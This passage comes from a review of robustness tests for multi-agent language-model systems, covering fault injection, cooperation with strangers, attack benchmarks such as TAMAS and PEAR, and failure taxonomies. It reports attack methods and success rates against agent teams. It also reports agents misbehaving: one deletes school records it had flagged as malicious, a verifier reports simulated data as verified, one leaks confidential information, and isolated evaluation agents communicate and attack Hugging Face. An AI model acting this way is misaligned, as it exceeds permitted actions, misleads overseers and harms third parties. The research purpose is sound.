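- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs a worker and checks the evidence it returns.
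- **Flat:** the sequential chain has an extra link that takes the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent.

For every combination, they ran each task three times without a fault and three times with each of six faults, for a total of 18,900 runs. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those failed. Some would have failed anyway, so they also calculated failure rates for only the runs whose matched fault-free run had succeeded. The sequential and hierarchical systems failed in about 97% of these runs, and the flat system failed in 37% to 62%, depending on the model.

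The damage depended heavily on which message was lost. The table shows DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rates on site-administration tasks that it had completed when no fault was injected.

| Topology | Request to the worker lost | Tool result lost | Final evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

A worker that loses a tool result can sometimes look up the data again. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with this fault, 82 later received another table from the site, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that did not receive another table all failed. After the worker handed over its final evidence, it made no more tool calls, so recovery then depended on another copy.

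The flat system had a copy of the evidence because its extra link carried the evidence around the fault. Across all tasks, this link raised the success rate by about 66 points when the final evidence went missing. The gain was below one point when the fault came earlier, before the worker had any evidence to copy.

This result is partly due to the test's design, because the testers damaged one route and left the other intact. When they put the fault on both routes in a smaller test, the flat system failed all 18 runs. The extra link is useful only if the same problem is unlikely to affect both routes.

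No single fault was worst for every task. In the flat system, false content in the final evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software repairs to fail. A score on one kind of task may therefore be a poor predictor of the score on another, even with the same agents and fault.

### Failures that nobody notices

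Zhou and colleagues had complete records of detection for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total. In 20.7% of these, the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The rate depended on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| False content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
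| Final evidence lost or too late | 0% |

A missing message usually stops the work, whereas an incomplete one can look normal. AgentChaos similarly found that truncated replies spread silently, although it injected faults into model replies rather than messages between agents.

The silent failures look somewhat worse than they were because a correct answer counted as a failure if it lacked the required evidence. In one forum task, a message lost three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted it. The system's answer was still correct, so a benchmark that checked only the answer would have counted this as a success. The stricter rule may still be right for an agent that authorizes payments, where a lucky guess isn't good enough.

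The extra link in the flat system did little to prevent silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs. Because the flat system had far fewer failures overall, silent ones made up just over half of its failures. A company that adds such a link might see fewer crashes and wrongly conclude that the remaining results are safe.

### Repairing the damage

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in a further 1,098 runs. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if necessary. The first kind fixed 72 of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, and the second fixed the other 34. Neither fixed any failures that the other fixed, so a system that faces both kinds of fault needs both protections.

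Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy is sound. The next table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, before and after the group added both protections.

| Where the fault strikes | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First delivery and later attempts to recover it | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, go further by replacing agents that fail. Their goal is to find a method Φ for building systems that gives the highest expected performance:

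Φ* = argmax E[P(Π, T, u)]

Here Π is the system the method builds for task T, u is a disturbance such as a crashed agent, and P is performance from 0 to 1. The expectation E averages over possible disturbances and the systems the method might build. Suppose a system scores 0.9 with a damaged prompt and 0.5 after a crash. If both faults are equally likely, its expected performance is 0.7 and its worst-case performance is 0.5. The expectation is more useful to someone who knows how often each fault occurs, but those frequencies may be unknown for a new system.

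In MA-Mesh, a software proxy intercepts each agent's output. The proxies check other agents' work against their role requirements and ask for corrections. If an agent keeps failing or doesn't reply in time, another agent creates a replacement. The table compares accuracy with GPT-4.1 mini on a task that involves building programs with graphical interfaces.

| System | No fault | Agents crash | Damaged prompts | Damaged outputs | All three |
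|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Challenger and Inspector | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% | 1.6% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% |

Averaged over the four kinds of disturbance and four benchmarks, MA-Mesh scored 32.5 points higher than Huang and colleagues' Challenger and Inspector. Unsurprisingly, the gap was largest when agents crashed, since an inspector can correct a bad message but can't restart an agent. When Lee and colleagues instead made tools fail or return noisy results, the average advantage fell to 4.6 points.

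Replacement and checking both seem to matter. On a web-development benchmark with all three disturbances, MA-Mesh scored 49.8%. Its score fell to 17.6% without the checks by other agents and to 4.1% without replacement. However, the tests were run on the assumption that the proxies and the agent that creates replacements never fail. They may fail in real systems, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that recovery can collapse when they do.

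Lee and colleagues also report the share of affected agents that each system identified. This measure leaves out false alarms, so an inspector that flagged every agent would get a perfect score. They argue that the Inspector did flag too many agents in some tests, which this measure can't show.

### Whether more agents and links help

ResMAS found that larger systems were generally more resilient, but MetaGPT did about as badly as a single agent under damaged prompts, despite having several agents. The likely reason is that extra agents can add either steps that must all succeed or alternatives in case one fails.

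If three agents do successive parts of a job and each independently has a 20% chance of crashing, the chance that all three keep working is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each agent instead does the whole job and any one answer is enough, the chance that at least one keeps working is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Extra agents in ResMAS mostly add alternatives, because every agent answers the same question and votes, whereas in MetaGPT they mostly add steps.

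The same distinction helps explain why hierarchical systems ranked first in Huang and colleagues' earlier comparison but did no better than sequential ones in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Both groups called their systems hierarchical, but Huang's had much more backup because a judge received competing answers from several agents, whereas Zhou's supervisor relied on evidence from one worker.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an extra link between agents helped when it carried an uncorrupted copy of something the receiver needed. It made almost no difference when both routes depended on the same lost request. Extra links can also spread a convincing error to more agents, and tests that inject random answers or drop messages barely cover that risk.

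The studies also differ on how much the choice of model matters. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the model fixed at most 4.5% of failures, while changing to the flat topology fixed 19.3% to 27.0%. But when Jia and colleagues inserted false facts into MetaGPT, GPT-5 kept 45.3% of its successes, compared with 23.3% for DeepSeek-V3. The type of fault probably explains much of this difference. A stronger model may recognize a false statement by comparing it with the original task, but no model can reliably reconstruct a price it never received.

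How long a fault lasts may matter as much as the topology. In AgentChaos's tests, some architectures were consistently more robust than others across four models, but faults that persisted throughout a run could cancel this advantage. Most of the gains from extra agents and links appear in tests where part of the system still works, such as an honest majority, a second route or a replacement agent. A provider outage that affects every agent at once would remove many of those alternatives.

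## Tests that change the other agents: strangers, rivals and attackers

The fault-injection tests used systems whose agents all shared a goal. An agent may also have to deal with agents that someone else controls. Suppose the worker in the Lisbon example negotiates the room price with the hotel's agent. The dates and the budget stay the same, but the hotel might switch to an agent that bargains harder, follows different conventions or tries to cheat guests. HELM can't test this kind of perturbation, because a HELM item has no other participants.

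### Working with strangers

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. This can be hard for an agent that has always trained with the same partners, because it may have learned habits that work only with them. For example, a worker might have learned that its planner leaves the return date blank for one-way trips, but a new planner might leave it blank because the user hasn't decided yet.

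Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a test for this kind of weakness. Their agents are not language models. They learn to play simple games by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A test has two parts: the game itself, called the substrate, and a background population of other players. It works as follows:

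1. A developer trains agents on the game. In one game, Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries grow poorly if nobody cleans the river.
2. The testers separately train a background population, which the developer's agents never meet during training.
3. The testers put members of both groups in the same game and record the rewards. The developer's agents get no further training.

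The score is the average reward of the agents under test:

Score = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here Rᵢ is player i's total reward, E is the average over possible games and players, cᵢ is 1 for an agent under test and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of agents under test.

Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain the design. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so it needs to test both cases. In visitor mode, background players outnumber the agents under test, which often have to pick up the local conventions. In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the test is usually whether they still cooperate when a few strangers are present. In a third mode, universalization, every player is a copy of the same agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

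The original suite had over 80 tests, each with two to 16 players. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximize the group's total reward were often less robust to new social situations than agents trained to maximize their own. One possible reason is that an agent trained for the group's benefit can rely on its partners to do their share, so it might keep cleaning the river while strangers take all the berries.

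*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the rule that agents already know the game, so that the score isolates the effect of unfamiliar players. HELM similarly misspells a question instead of choosing a new one. But a new partner, unlike a typo, also changes how much reward is available. An agent that collects 10 berries among generous players and 5 among greedy ones has not necessarily become worse at the game, since 5 may be the most anyone could collect among greedy players. It is therefore fairer to compare different agents facing the same strangers than to compare one agent's scores with old and new partners.

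The method also penalizes teams with fixed roles, because the testers draw each agent independently. If the population contains planners, workers and checkers, they might draw three planners and no workers. Drawing agents independently makes sense for cars on a public road, but less sense for a company's own team of agents, where the developer assigns the roles.

### Language-model agents with mixed motives

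The hotel's agent and the guest's agent both want a booking but disagree about the price. Such a situation is called mixed-motive because the participants' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Melting Pot method to language-model agents in these situations and reports on a contest held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

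The contest used five simulated settings: coordinating on a pub, haggling, forming a state, collective action by workers, and a reality show. Agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master determined what happened and calculated the scores. Contestants wrote only the software around the language model, such as the code for memory and processing observations. This kept teams with larger budgets from winning by using a stronger model.

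Contestants first tested their agents on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the agents on scenarios the contestants had not seen, with background players whose strategies included naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. As in Melting Pot, the agent under test could be in the majority or the minority. The agent's score depended on the share of all participants who ended up playing cooperative strategies together.

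The organizers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, as in chess, and the top five then played one another to decide the winner. Some agents had moderate success in negotiation but did much worse in complex situations where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm, such as getting reluctant workers to join a collective action.

These results are harder to interpret as robustness scores than HELM's. The final scenarios could change both the context and the other players, so a poor result might come from either. Elo ratings only compare agents with their competitors, so the ratings could stay the same even if every agent did half as well with strangers as with familiar partners. The contest also took place in 2024, so it is weak evidence about how well current models cooperate.

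### Good for the user, bad for the group

An agent can be robust for its own user while making others worse off. Suppose a booking agent reserves a room at each of five hotels and cancels four of them at the last minute. This protects its user if one hotel loses the booking or raises the price. In a city with 300 free rooms and 100 visitors, one such agent does little harm, because if the other 99 agents each reserve one room, all 100 agents together hold only 104.

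If all 100 agents reserve five rooms each, the first 60 take every room and the other 40 get none, although the city has three rooms for every visitor. A visitor-mode test with a single such agent would give it an excellent score, but the universalization test would reveal the problem.

Individual robustness is how well an agent serves its own user when the other agents change, while group robustness is how well all the participants do. The main Melting Pot score measures individual robustness, because it leaves the background players' rewards out of the average. In Clean Up, an agent that only picks berries could therefore score well among strangers who keep the river clean.

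Leibo and colleagues recognized this and proposed two further measures. One is the average reward of the background players, which would show whether the new agents harm them. The other is how unequally any benefit or harm is spread among them. A tester can compute both from the same games with little extra effort.

The two kinds of robustness can also conflict in the other direction. An agent that accepts whatever price the hotel asks makes negotiations go smoothly, but its user pays too much. The Concordia contest mostly avoided this conflict because Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the available opportunities for mutual gain. This is a reasonable way to test cooperation, but it can't show how an agent behaves when it would do better by being selfish.

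### Attacks on teams of agents

Strangers and rivals pursue their own goals, whereas an attacker tries to make the system fail or misuse its tools. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2026), published at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is a benchmark of such attacks. It covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a team of four agents for each. It has ten examples of each of six kinds of attack in each domain, 300 in all, plus 100 harmless tasks.

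The group tested ten language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the teams in two software frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI. The table averages the published attack success rates across the ten models for three AutoGen arrangements. In Magentic-One, a lead agent directs the others. In Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in Swarm, each agent chooses which agent goes next.

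| Kind of attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority in the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious instructions in outside material | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent produces false or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

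The low figures for collusion are only partly reassuring. An attack counted as successful only if both colluding agents carried out their part. At least one of the two did so in 22% of cases in Magentic-One, 34% in Round Robin and 22% in Swarm. The teams also rarely refused to take part. In most of the failed attacks, the agents tried to carry out the attack but couldn't, so more capable agents might succeed more often.

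The figures for false or useless output have a different problem. An attack could succeed by making the team fail its task, but the teams also failed many harmless tasks, so a model acting as judge had to decide whether the bad agent had caused the failure. Compared with human labels, the judge scored 80% for this attack and 75% for contradicting agents, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Running the same tasks with an honest agent in place of the bad one would give a better estimate of the damage.

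Agents sometimes recognized that a request was harmful and carried it out anyway. One agent was told to delete all of a school's quiz records, flagged the instruction as potentially malicious, and then deleted the records.

### The Effective Robustness Score

A team that refuses every request is safe from most attacks but useless. Kavathekar and colleagues therefore combine safety and usefulness in an Effective Robustness Score (ERS). For each kind of attack, they first sort the outcomes into four groups and calculate:

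Safety = A₁ + 0.5A₂ − 0.5A₃ − A₄

A₁ is the percentage of cases in which the team refused at once, A₂ the percentage in which it started and then refused, A₃ the percentage in which it tried to comply but failed, and A₄ the percentage in which the attack succeeded. The result can range from −100 to 100. They rescale it to run from 0 to 100 and average it over the six kinds of attack to get S. They then combine S with P, the average percentage of the necessary tools that the team uses correctly on harmless tasks:

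ERS = 2SP / (S + P)

The ERS is the harmonic mean of S and P, so it stays low if either number is low. With GPT-4 in Magentic-One, S was 35.4 and P was 69, which gives an ERS of 46.8. A team with perfect safety that completed no tasks would get 0.

The rescaling makes the score harder to interpret. Recalculating the published figures shows that, for each kind of attack, the worst result among the tested systems becomes 0 and the best becomes 100. GPT-4's safety score of 35.4 would be about 16 if the formula's full range from −100 to 100 were used. Adding one much safer system would lower the other systems' scores, even though they had not changed.

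The highest-scoring system in the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B with its agents working in sequence in CrewAI, had a safety score of 91.5 and an ERS of 80.7. An agent producing false or useless output still defeated it in 40% of cases, so it is less secure than those scores suggest. On the full range, its safety score would be about 49.

The ERS also doesn't measure whether the team completes the user's real task during an attack, because P comes from tasks with no attack. A team that stops work whenever it detects a threat could have a high ERS, even though an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded.

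The comparison between frameworks may be the most useful finding. Llama's ERS was only 22.3 in AutoGen's Round Robin, compared with 80.7 in CrewAI. Malicious instructions in the user's request succeeded in 88% of cases in Round Robin and 2% in CrewAI. Since both systems used the same model, a robustness score for the model alone would not have reliably predicted how either would perform. Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that CrewAI may be safer because it assigns tasks to agents at the start instead of during the work. But the other models improved much less than Llama, so this can't be the whole explanation.

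### Attacks on the planner

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, studied where an attack does the most damage in a system of two agents, a planner that divides up the work and an executor that uses the tools. They gave the system 84 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. The attacks aimed to cause harmful actions such as unauthorized payments, leak private information, or waste the system's computing resources.

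When the malicious request came directly from the user, harmful actions succeeded in 81% to 93% of cases and privacy leaks in 69% to 81%, depending on the models. The group then attacked the system while it worked on ordinary tasks. The next table shows how often these attacks succeeded with GPT-5-mini as the planner and GPT-5-nano as the executor.

| Where the attack enters | Harmful actions | Privacy leaks |
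|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 72.7% |
| The planner's message to the executor | 60.6% | 52.9% |
| The executor's reply to the planner | 76.1% | 57.4% |

Attacks on the planner's first input succeeded most often, probably because a corrupted plan affects every later step. Attacks on the executor's reply succeeded more often than attacks on the message to the executor, perhaps because the planner also reads the reply. With Gemini models, the planner's first input was again the weakest point for harmful actions, but attacks on the message to the executor succeeded more often than attacks on its reply.

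Dong and colleagues also tested attackers who could change an agent's standing instructions. When the agents ran on GPT models, changing the planner's instructions was more effective than changing the executor's (84.4% against 70.9% for harmful actions). With Gemini, the two were nearly equal, at about 85%. Unlike attacks through the user's request, these attacks require control of part of the system, so the figures are mainly relevant to companies that worry about insiders or stolen passwords.

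More surprisingly, the group claims that systems that perform better on ordinary tasks are also easier to attack. It suggests that models that are good at following instructions also follow harmful ones. This would be the opposite of HELM's result, where accuracy and robustness rose together. The claim is plausible and fits the earlier finding that GPT-5 obeyed a bad instruction more strictly than a weaker model did.

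But the evidence for it is thin. The comparison covers three pairs of models from each of two families. In the group's main example, one pair scored about 72% on ordinary tasks and 82.5% on vulnerability to harmful requests, while another scored about 70% and 81%. The 1.5-point difference in vulnerability is smaller than the 2.7-point standard error of the first pair's result, so it could easily be due to chance.

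### Agents that may do anything

Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, whether through error or malice. It might give wrong answers, or tell different partners different things. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A method that works against Byzantine agents should not depend on guessing what they will do.

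Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, applied this idea to language-model agents that answer questions together without a leader. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, every agent first answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. The agents then repeat four steps:

1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It rates the answers it receives, ignoring how confident the senders claim to be.
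3. Among the answers it rates below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest.
4. It revises its own answer using those that remain.

The method assumes that each reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours. It also requires that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Discarding F messages then can't split the network into isolated parts.

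Under these conditions, Lee, Yun and colleagues show that a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it rates lower than every answer from the reliable agents. The guarantee covers only the agent's own ratings, so an agent that wrongly prefers a convincing mistake to a correct answer may still be misled even though the guarantee holds. Someone also has to choose F in advance, usually without knowing how many agents will be bad.

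Most of the experiments set F to 3 and had seven agents: four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary. The adversary gave unreliable answers and claimed to be certain of them. The table compares the new method with an earlier one, CP-WBFT, which relies on agents' reported confidence. It shows the strong agents' average accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion, with every agent linked to every other.

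| Questions and strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics contest, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

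The last test had three adversaries and no weak agents. Self-Anchored Consensus prevented the collapse that occurred with the older method, with both weak and very strong models. But in four of the six rows, the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every contest problem correctly before the discussion started, so listening to the others could only lower its score.

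The weak agents had more room to improve, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. The method is therefore most useful when a team needs its weaker members to improve, or when nobody knows which members are strong. But with seven agents and six rounds, it requires 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if the agents simply answer and vote.

These tests covered questions with one correct answer, and the agents had no tools. In the Lisbon example, the agents would have to agree on a hotel, and there may be no single correct choice. A bad agent with access to the booking tool could also do damage without persuading anyone.

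### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Running a fixed set of attacks takes far fewer resources than searching for each model's weak points, a step HELM left out. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the fixed set is also useful for comparing versions of a system. If an update raises the success rate of the same attacks from 10% to 40%, the developer has good reason to delay the release.

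A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. As with the altered versions of a HELM question, testing another attack can lower a system's worst score but never raise it, so the worst score over the tested attacks is an optimistic estimate of how the system would do against the best possible attack. The benchmark can't measure the size of this gap, which could be small or very large.

Averages understate the risk even more, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The six kinds of attack in TAMAS succeeded against GPT-4 in Magentic-One about 40% of the time on average, but false claims of authority succeeded 82% of the time.

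Attackers can also try more than once. Malicious instructions in outside material succeeded against GPT-4o in Magentic-One in only 8% of cases. But if each attempt had an independent 8% chance, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The attempts may not be independent, since the attack might succeed only on the same few tasks every time. Repeating it on a safe task would then achieve nothing, but the attacker could look for a vulnerable one.

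The choice of attacks also depends on what the designers thought of. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) specifies six attacks too, but they target the protocols that agents use to find one another and exchange work. It groups the risks into supply-chain manipulation and weaknesses in the protocol's logic. A system could do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on the other.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tried a seventh kind of attack, in which a bad agent used only persuasion. It failed against every model and configuration, and they suggest that current agents may be fairly robust to persuasion alone. However, Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Amayuelas and colleagues in which agents were persuaded to abandon their tasks. The attack in TAMAS may have failed only because this particular persuader wasn't very good.

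The Byzantine experiments have a similar weakness. A Byzantine agent may do anything, but Lee, Yun and colleagues tested a single adversarial behaviour, which they acknowledge as a limitation. False confidence is effective against CP-WBFT because that method relies on self-reported confidence, which their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores. An attacker who knew how Self-Anchored Consensus worked would target the agents' judgement of the answers instead. The large gap between the two methods is good evidence that agents shouldn't trust self-reported confidence, but it doesn't show how well Self-Anchored Consensus would perform against an attack designed for it.

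## Failures observed in traces and in real incidents

Testers choose which faults and attacks to inject, so a system can pass every test and still fail in ways they didn't think of. To find failures that occur when no fault or attack is injected, several groups have read traces, the step-by-step records of what agents wrote and did. The failures they found overlap only partly with the injected ones.

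### A taxonomy of 14 failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Six expert annotators developed it from traces of seven multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They used grounded theory, sorting the failures without a list of categories to start from. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the labels on a larger scale, and the final collection has 1,642 traces.

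The group measured agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose chance alone would produce 60% agreement, because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. Two annotators who agree on 95% of labels then have a kappa of 0.35 / 0.40, or about 0.88, which is the value the human annotators reached. o1 reached 0.77, which in this example would mean agreement on about 91% of labels. These are good results, but they show only that different readers apply the labels in the same way, and the labels could still be wrong about causes.

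| Category | Examples | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements; repeating steps; not knowing when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input | 32.3% |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little; approving a wrong result | 23.5% |

An earlier version of the study, with just over 200 traces, gave shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, as quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The order of the categories stayed the same when the number of traces grew substantially.

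Cemri and colleagues also tried to prevent some of these failures by rewriting agents' instructions and changing the system's topology. On a set of programming tasks, the changes raised ChatDev's success rate from 25.0% to 40.6%, so it still failed on most attempts. Some of the gain may also be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with 8 and 13 successes in only 32 tasks.

### Where the errors begin

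A MAST label describes the failure a reader sees, which may be far from the error that caused it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace each of 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. Seven runs came from Cemri and colleagues' collection, and the other 88 from Who&When, a public set of failed runs in which people had labelled the responsible agent and the decisive mistake.

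| How the first error arose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Invented fact, result or check | 25 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 |
| Faulty tool or connection | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| Problem in the outside environment | 1 |

Tools and the environment account for only eight of the 95 errors, although they are among the easiest for a tester to break. These runs took place in sandboxes, so the share might be higher in a company whose services often go down.

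In the Who&When runs, the first error came a median of 18% of the way through. A tester who wants to imitate these failures should put errors in the plan or the early facts rather than in the final message.

The MAST label "incorrect verification" is a poor guide to what caused a failure. Of the 44 runs that received it, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a faulty handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. A better checker might need to examine the plan in runs that began with a wrong decision and trace the source of a fact in runs that began with an invented one.

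In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of those runs, acknowledged it and carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. One verifier noted that some gym distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already present when the error arose. In the other 36 it appeared later, when agents may already have relied on the error.

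Agents noticed a problem and responded in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but this rarely helped and never completely removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough to correct the error in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

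### Newer models, separate owners

The runs that Wang and colleagues read come from collections published in 2025. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had private documents and tools. The 488 scenarios ranged from legal work, where the agents shared a goal, to contract negotiations, where their interests conflicted.

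Verification problems persisted. The group found no case of an agent refetching a document or repeating a query to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but otherwise they ran checks only when the surrounding system required them. Because the group relied heavily on automated tagging, it may have missed a few checks, but it is unlikely to have missed regular checking.

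Coordination problems persisted too. Lead agents often contacted no other agents unless the instructions mentioned documents that another agent held. One said that an expert's report had not been provided, but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. Lead agents also submitted work before the other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

Other failures arose because the agents had different owners. In one dispute over a service outage, the vendor's agent and the client's agent filed matching $24,000 settlements that passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the outage, and it scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct.

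The broad pattern in MAST therefore held, with some additions. This evidence can't show whether newer models fail less often, because Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how frequently, and their scenarios differ from the earlier ones.

### Failures outside the agents' work

Some failures happen in the software around the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of all 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that a model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the lead agent. Those agents may also have made mistakes, but fixing only those mistakes would not have stopped the crashes.

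There is much less evidence from commercial use. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in which deployed agents ran in loops, retried without limit or exhausted their budgets. The catalogue covers token spending, so it can't show how common these problems are compared with other failures, such as wrong answers.

Operators may also be wrong about how their agents are connected. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

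A diagram of the intended topology would have shown 1,200 agents with no connections between them. An evaluator working from it might have tested one agent and treated the rest as independent repetitions of the same test. Once agents exchange messages, one agent's discovery or mistake can affect hundreds of others, and calculations that assume independence no longer apply. The incident shows that the actual topology may differ from the one an evaluator writes down, though a single incident can't show how often this happens.

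*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that systems trained to choose their own topology can settle on different ones because of their training data and chance.

### What the injected faults miss

Many injected faults also occur naturally. The traces contain unworkable plans, false facts, vague requests and damaged handoffs. The largest gap between injected and observed faults is in things that agents fail to do. A tester can insert a wrong date into a message, but to test for a missing check, the tester has to create a situation that needs one and see whether any agent makes it.

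Some test suites cover little of this. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, mostly examines failures in the first two MAST categories and states that its focus on verification is limited. The table lists other observed failures that few of the tests in the previous sections cover.

| Observed failure | Closest existing test | What that test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent never contacts the one that has the information | Lost or misdirected messages | The agent never tries to send a message |
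| Agents keep repeating a step or don't know when to stop | Repeated or looping messages | The agents cause the repetition themselves |
| An agent reveals private information in ordinary work | Attacks that aim to leak private information | There is no attacker |
| A correct minority gives in to the rest of the group | An adversary who gives bad answers with false confidence | All the agents are honest |
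| The surrounding software supplies an answer after a crash | Crashed agents | The run appears to have finished normally |
| Agents communicate outside the planned topology | None of those described | The evaluator doesn't know the connection exists |

The example of the correct minority comes from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which agents estimated probabilities and criticized one another's views. In another case from that paper, agents settled near the middle of their estimates, a failure that fits no single MAST label cleanly. Even a taxonomy built from real traces can therefore miss failures that other systems produce.

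### From failed runs to causes

The share of each failure type in these studies depends heavily on which systems the researchers chose. In the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues read, invention was the first error in 39% of runs by CaptainAgent, which assembles teams of experts, but in only 7% of runs by Magentic-One. The overall figure was 26%, but it would have been about 10% if nine-tenths of the runs had come from Magentic-One and the rest from CaptainAgent. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system are often limited in variety and tend to recur, so a company may learn more from its own traces.

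Collections of failures also leave out the successful runs, which makes it difficult to tell a harmful habit from a common one. Suppose a system fails in 60 of 100 runs, and its agents skip a check in 45 of the 60. Skipping the check looks like the main problem. But the conclusion depends on the 40 successes:

| Successful runs that also skipped the check | Failure rate when agents skip it | Failure rate when they don't |
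|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 of 40 | 90% | 30% |

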